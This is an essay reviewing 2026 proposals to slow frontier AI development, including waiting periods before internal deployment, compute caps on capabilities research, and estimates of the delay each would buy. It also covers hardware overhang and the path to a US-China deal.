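One problem with approval is that it comes too close to the danger. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should slow down earlier, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. He also imagines a magic box that always knows whether using a model would cause direct harm. A regulator with this box would still miss some dangers. For example, spies could steal a company's methods before it had built anything dangerous, and use them to build a dangerous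 model elsewhere. A promise to stop later is also less convincing to rivals than slowing down now, and a sudden stop might leave governments too little time to negotiate.

Westover's other argument is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let companies continue, and he expects them to approve dangerous models. The companies would then carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Reviewers might also favour some companies over others.

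Amodei's proposal covers training and internal use, so it partly addresses the point about the cliff, but it doesn't address the point about safety cases. Westover also admits that approval could hold up safe models for too long, which would delay AI's benefits and might let an adversary take the lead. A regulator with poor tests could both approve dangerous models and delay safe ones. This is a serious weakness in any plan that relies on approval alone, and it is why the AI Futures Project prefers rules that slow every company down without requiring anyone to decide first which models are dangerous.

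### Waiting periods

Amodei's speed limit is a rule of this kind. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could later make the wait much longer. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the wait "a control rod", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. As an experiment, Anthropic has already promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

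The wait slows research by forcing the company to use an older model. The size of the slowdown depends on how quickly models are improving. Suppose research speed is proportional to the ability of the AI that assists it. If this ability doubles every year, research with a 60-day-old model is about 11% slower than with the newest one. If it doubles every 60 days, research runs at half speed. The wait therefore slows research more as development accelerates, which may be when people most need it to.

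Lawmakers would have to say exactly when the wait starts and which models it covers. In annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the rules work roughly as follows:

1. During training, the company regularly saves copies of the model. It sends an auditor a hash of each copy, which is a short code that identifies the exact weights.
2. For a fixed number of days afterwards, staff may use that copy only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.
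3. The company may keep training the model in the meantime.
4. In an emergency, the auditor may release one copy early, for example if a harmful model is already causing damage and the new one could help to stop it.

The rule covers a family of models as soon as any copy is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Without this comparison, a company could release a series of slightly better models and claim that none was a significant advance. annawang's proposal lets training continue during the wait, partly because a halt would lead companies to save fewer copies for testing and would leave better methods to pile up unused.

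Others want a much longer wait. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier should assist AI research. As stopgaps, Westover suggests a six-month wait or a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research. A fixed limit on which models may assist research, called a freeze, has a greater effect the longer it lasts, because the permitted models fall further behind the best ones every month.

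### Caps on research compute

A government could also limit the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes such a cap. Companies would keep all their chips but use more of them to serve customers and study safety. The table shows the paper's example of a company before and after the cap.

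| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer data used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research that adds little capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A company could make up for some of the lost research through higher sales. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) points out that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested a similar change at Meta, but adds that cynics might say Meta was never very good at making breakthroughs.

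He also thinks limits like these are easy to game. To make this harder, companies would record and classify every job on their chips, publish the totals (perhaps every two weeks), and let an independent auditor check them. Each report would also describe a random sample of projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit on their website that the basic version could not withstand determined cheating. They worry most about attacks such as moving research to outside computers and labelling capabilities research as something else. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, two-fifths more than a 15% cap would allow.

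Capabilities research is also hard to define. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. A looser definition would let companies present almost anything as safety work, but a strict one makes some useful alignment research compete for the capped share. For example, an experiment on getting a model to follow instructions more reliably might well count as capabilities research.

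Lifland argues that waiting periods need the same audits as caps. A company could break a waiting period by running its newest model on unmonitored computers, so an auditor has to account for the company's compute under either rule.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) explains that a cap on R&D compute slows research at once, because experiments need chips, while a waiting period before deployment has more effect in the long term. The comparison slightly favours caps but concludes that, politics aside, using both would be best.

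New evidence about what is speeding up research at Anthropic also favours caps. METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration there to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that as AI helped its researchers produce more ideas, the company had good reason to buy more compute to test them. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress in software, meaning methods and data, is proportional to

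labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If a company cut research compute from 66% of its total to 15% and its labour stayed the same, software would progress at (15/66)^0.45, or about 51%, of its previous speed. Progress would probably slow more than that, because AI agents do some of the labour and they need compute too.

A company could also take compute for safety research from customers, without slowing capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare this with taking compute from capabilities research. In the model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking compute from customers and spending it on safety early reduces that chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases, the best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage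 point.

This result counts against pacing, since it suggests that compute for safety research matters much more than delay. But the regulator in Gan's model also limits how long any new capability can be delayed, so the model offers little evidence about slowdowns lasting many years. The result also depends on extra compute producing useful safety knowledge. If alignment research is held back by slow human thinking, or by experiments that must run one after another, compute would be less valuable relative to time than the model suggests.

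### How much time the proposals would gain

The AI Futures Project has estimated how long the proposed measures would delay two milestones. One is full automation of AI research, when AI matches the best human researchers. The other is when AI can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
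| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are median estimates. The first row assumes that the company keeps waiting 14 days throughout the period of rapid automation. The second assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a company's models, which Lifland calls generous.

In one model, delaying a pre-training run by six weeks while other research continues would push dangerous capabilities back by only 2 or 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. By contrast, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would cause about a year's delay to the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI research by AI makes progress faster and faster.

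Gould and Bostock ran the group's model separately and got similar results for superintelligence, which comes later than either milestone in the table. A 60-day wait delays it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is longer than the wait because each model starts helping researchers late, so its successor arrives late and starts helping even later. But it is not many times longer, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

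In the AI Futures Project's model, capability depends on how much compute developers use for training and how efficiently their software uses it. Software improves through research, which needs people, AI systems and compute for experiments. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, but it also produces better AI, which speeds up research.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a modified version of the model to work out the effect of a large cut in research compute. The reasoning runs as follows:

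1. Suppose a company cuts its research compute by a factor of *k*. Its research effort falls by a smaller factor, *r*, because research does not depend on compute alone.
2. With less compute for training, the company needs better software to reach the same capability. If development as a whole becomes *N* times slower, its software has to be *k*/*N* times as efficient as it would otherwise have been at that point.
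3. Software that is already more efficient is harder to improve. If *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder, this slows progress by a further factor of (*k*/*N*)^*β*.
4. The total slowdown is therefore *N* = *r*(*k*/*N*)^*β*, which gives *N* = (*r* × *k*^*β*)^(1/(1 + *β*)).

For example, if a tenfold cut in compute reduces research effort fourfold and *β* is 1, development becomes about 6.3 times slower (√(4 × 10)). The median simulation result is about 6, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8.

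The same relationship gives a rough check on the estimate for the 15% cap. A fall from 66% to 15% is a 4.4-fold cut, which would make development about three times slower. If the intelligence explosion would otherwise have reached some milestone in six months, it would take about eighteen, a delay of one year. Across the 80% range, the delay would be about 7 to 17 months.

The forecasts behind these delays are even less certain. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) builds a variant of the AI Futures Project's model that separates two kinds of research judgement. AI can learn to predict which small experiments will work on a larger scale because feedback comes quickly. Learning which results will matter in the real world is harder because good measurements are scarce. If AI improves at both equally fast, as in the original model, the variant's date for automating nearly all white-collar work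 is June 2027. If it improves at the harder kind a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. Changing this one assumption moves the date by 20 months, more than any waiting period in the table would.

Compute limits matter more in an earlier model. According to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of AI time horizons. The current doubling time, which METR estimates at 3.6 months, would become 7.2 months. Public models that can now manage 27-hour tasks would reach about 85 hours after a year, instead of 270. But the model assumes that progress in methods depends on compute for experiments, which rules out runaway progress driven by software alone. If AI systems could find better methods without many more experiments, the slowdown would be smaller.

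### Whether the delay is long enough

Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would gain less time than that, but it may still be worth adopting because its downsides are so small. By Carlsmith's measure, reducing the risk from AI by a tenth of a percentage point would more than justify a one-month delay.

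The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days with each generation of Claude is far too small. Suppose Claude is six generations away from the point where nobody can stop it from improving itself. If all progress stopped during each wait, the company would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. The real gain would probably be smaller, because research would continue with older models.

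Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and criticised Amodei for wanting to slow to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate, and that the driver has to stop. He also condemns Amodei for not adopting the longer wait without guarantees from competitors, because a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. Amodei could answer that a company that slows down alone may be overtaken by a less careful one, but that is a much better argument against stopping than against a 60-day wait, which by these estimates would set Anthropic back a few months at most.

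Lifland thinks a year or two would not be enough either. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Larsen and Dean also consider their cap most likely insufficient to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year it gains to set up something more lasting.

Leicht worries about the opposite mistake, that of halting AI progress and then resuming it in a worse position. This could happen if rivals caught up or other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, grew during the halt. But he supports preparing to pace AI, because governments could adjust the speed to what society can handle. If nobody designs a good method beforehand, he expects frightened politicians to choose a crude one, such as shutting down a company or banning all new models. He thinks even people who want fast progress might therefore prefer a moderate slowdown.

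It is also hard to know when to slow down. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof worries that governments might stop development before the critical period and restart it too soon. They might then have no more time during the critical period than if they had never paused, and possibly less. felipecalerof proposes controls that governments can adjust: a hard cap on a company's total research compute, a tax below the cap that rises with use, and a limit on individual training runs. The caps would guard against sudden dangers such as misalignment, and the tax would slow changes that society needs time to adapt to.

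### What happens when a limit ends

Another common objection is that a slowdown only postpones progress and makes it more sudden. If companies keep buying chips while a rule stops them from using them for research, unused capacity builds up, which people in the field call a hardware overhang. When the rule ends, the companies could train much larger models almost immediately.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a rapid jump follows only if the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and if progress can largely catch up with where it would otherwise have been.

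A 15% cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research would create a much larger overhang than a 60-day waiting period, which holds back only models from the last 60 days. Under the cap, a company would keep its chips and use them for customers. If the cap ended overnight, the company could raise the share from 15% to 66%, giving this research 4.4 times as much compute. Growth in the company's total compute would add to the jump. ronbodkin assumes that compute grows by about 180% a year, which would multiply it by almost eight in two years. If the cap ended then, the company would have about 34 times as much compute for capabilities research as when the cap began.

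Catching up would still take time. The company would first have to move chips away from paying customers. Experiments that depend on one another's results must run in order, and a large training run takes weeks or months. Even if the company caught up completely, it would only be where it would have been without the cap, and society would have had extra time in between. The danger is that the final stretch would be faster, when safety researchers most needed time to study each new model.

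Governments could reduce this danger by lifting the limit gradually. If a 15% cap rose by 6% of its current level each month, it would take about two years to reach 66%. The harder problem is an unplanned end to the limit, which could happen if a treaty collapses or a newly elected government repeals the law.

### From a slowdown to an international deal

The AI Futures Project sees domestic pacing as a way to gain time for diplomacy. Its preferred outcome is "Plan A", the scenario described in *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. The countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could presumably destroy the other's AI chips if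 the deal broke down. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its other options include Plan S, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Publishing all research would help with the international review of secret methods, which Carlsmith finds an especially difficult problem. Inside the United States, a neutral agency can review a company's secret methods without passing them to competitors. An international agency would probably employ Chinese and American reviewers, and each government would expect the other's reviewers to report back. If the methods were already public, nobody would need to keep them from the reviewers, and international approval of new models would become much easier.

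But the leading country would have to give up its lead in research methods, and Carlsmith expects its security officials to resist that. Secret projects could also use the published methods, which would make any chips that inspectors had missed more dangerous.

The scenario's dates are another difficulty. According to ronbodkin, the AI Futures Project's median forecast is now that AI will be able to automate nearly all white-collar work by July 2027. If the 15% cap delayed this by a year, it would still happen before the scenario's deal. Reaching the deal first would require a longer slowdown or much faster diplomacy.

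Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. Slowing down at home would also give governments practice. Auditors who had spent a year checking American companies' compute would know much more about which checks work and which ones companies can evade before a treaty depended on them.

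If China seemed determined to race whatever the United States offered, Lifland would switch to Plan B, in which American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States tried to slow China down. Westover says this would involve sabotage, so it would carry the same risk of conflict as other threats against data centres.
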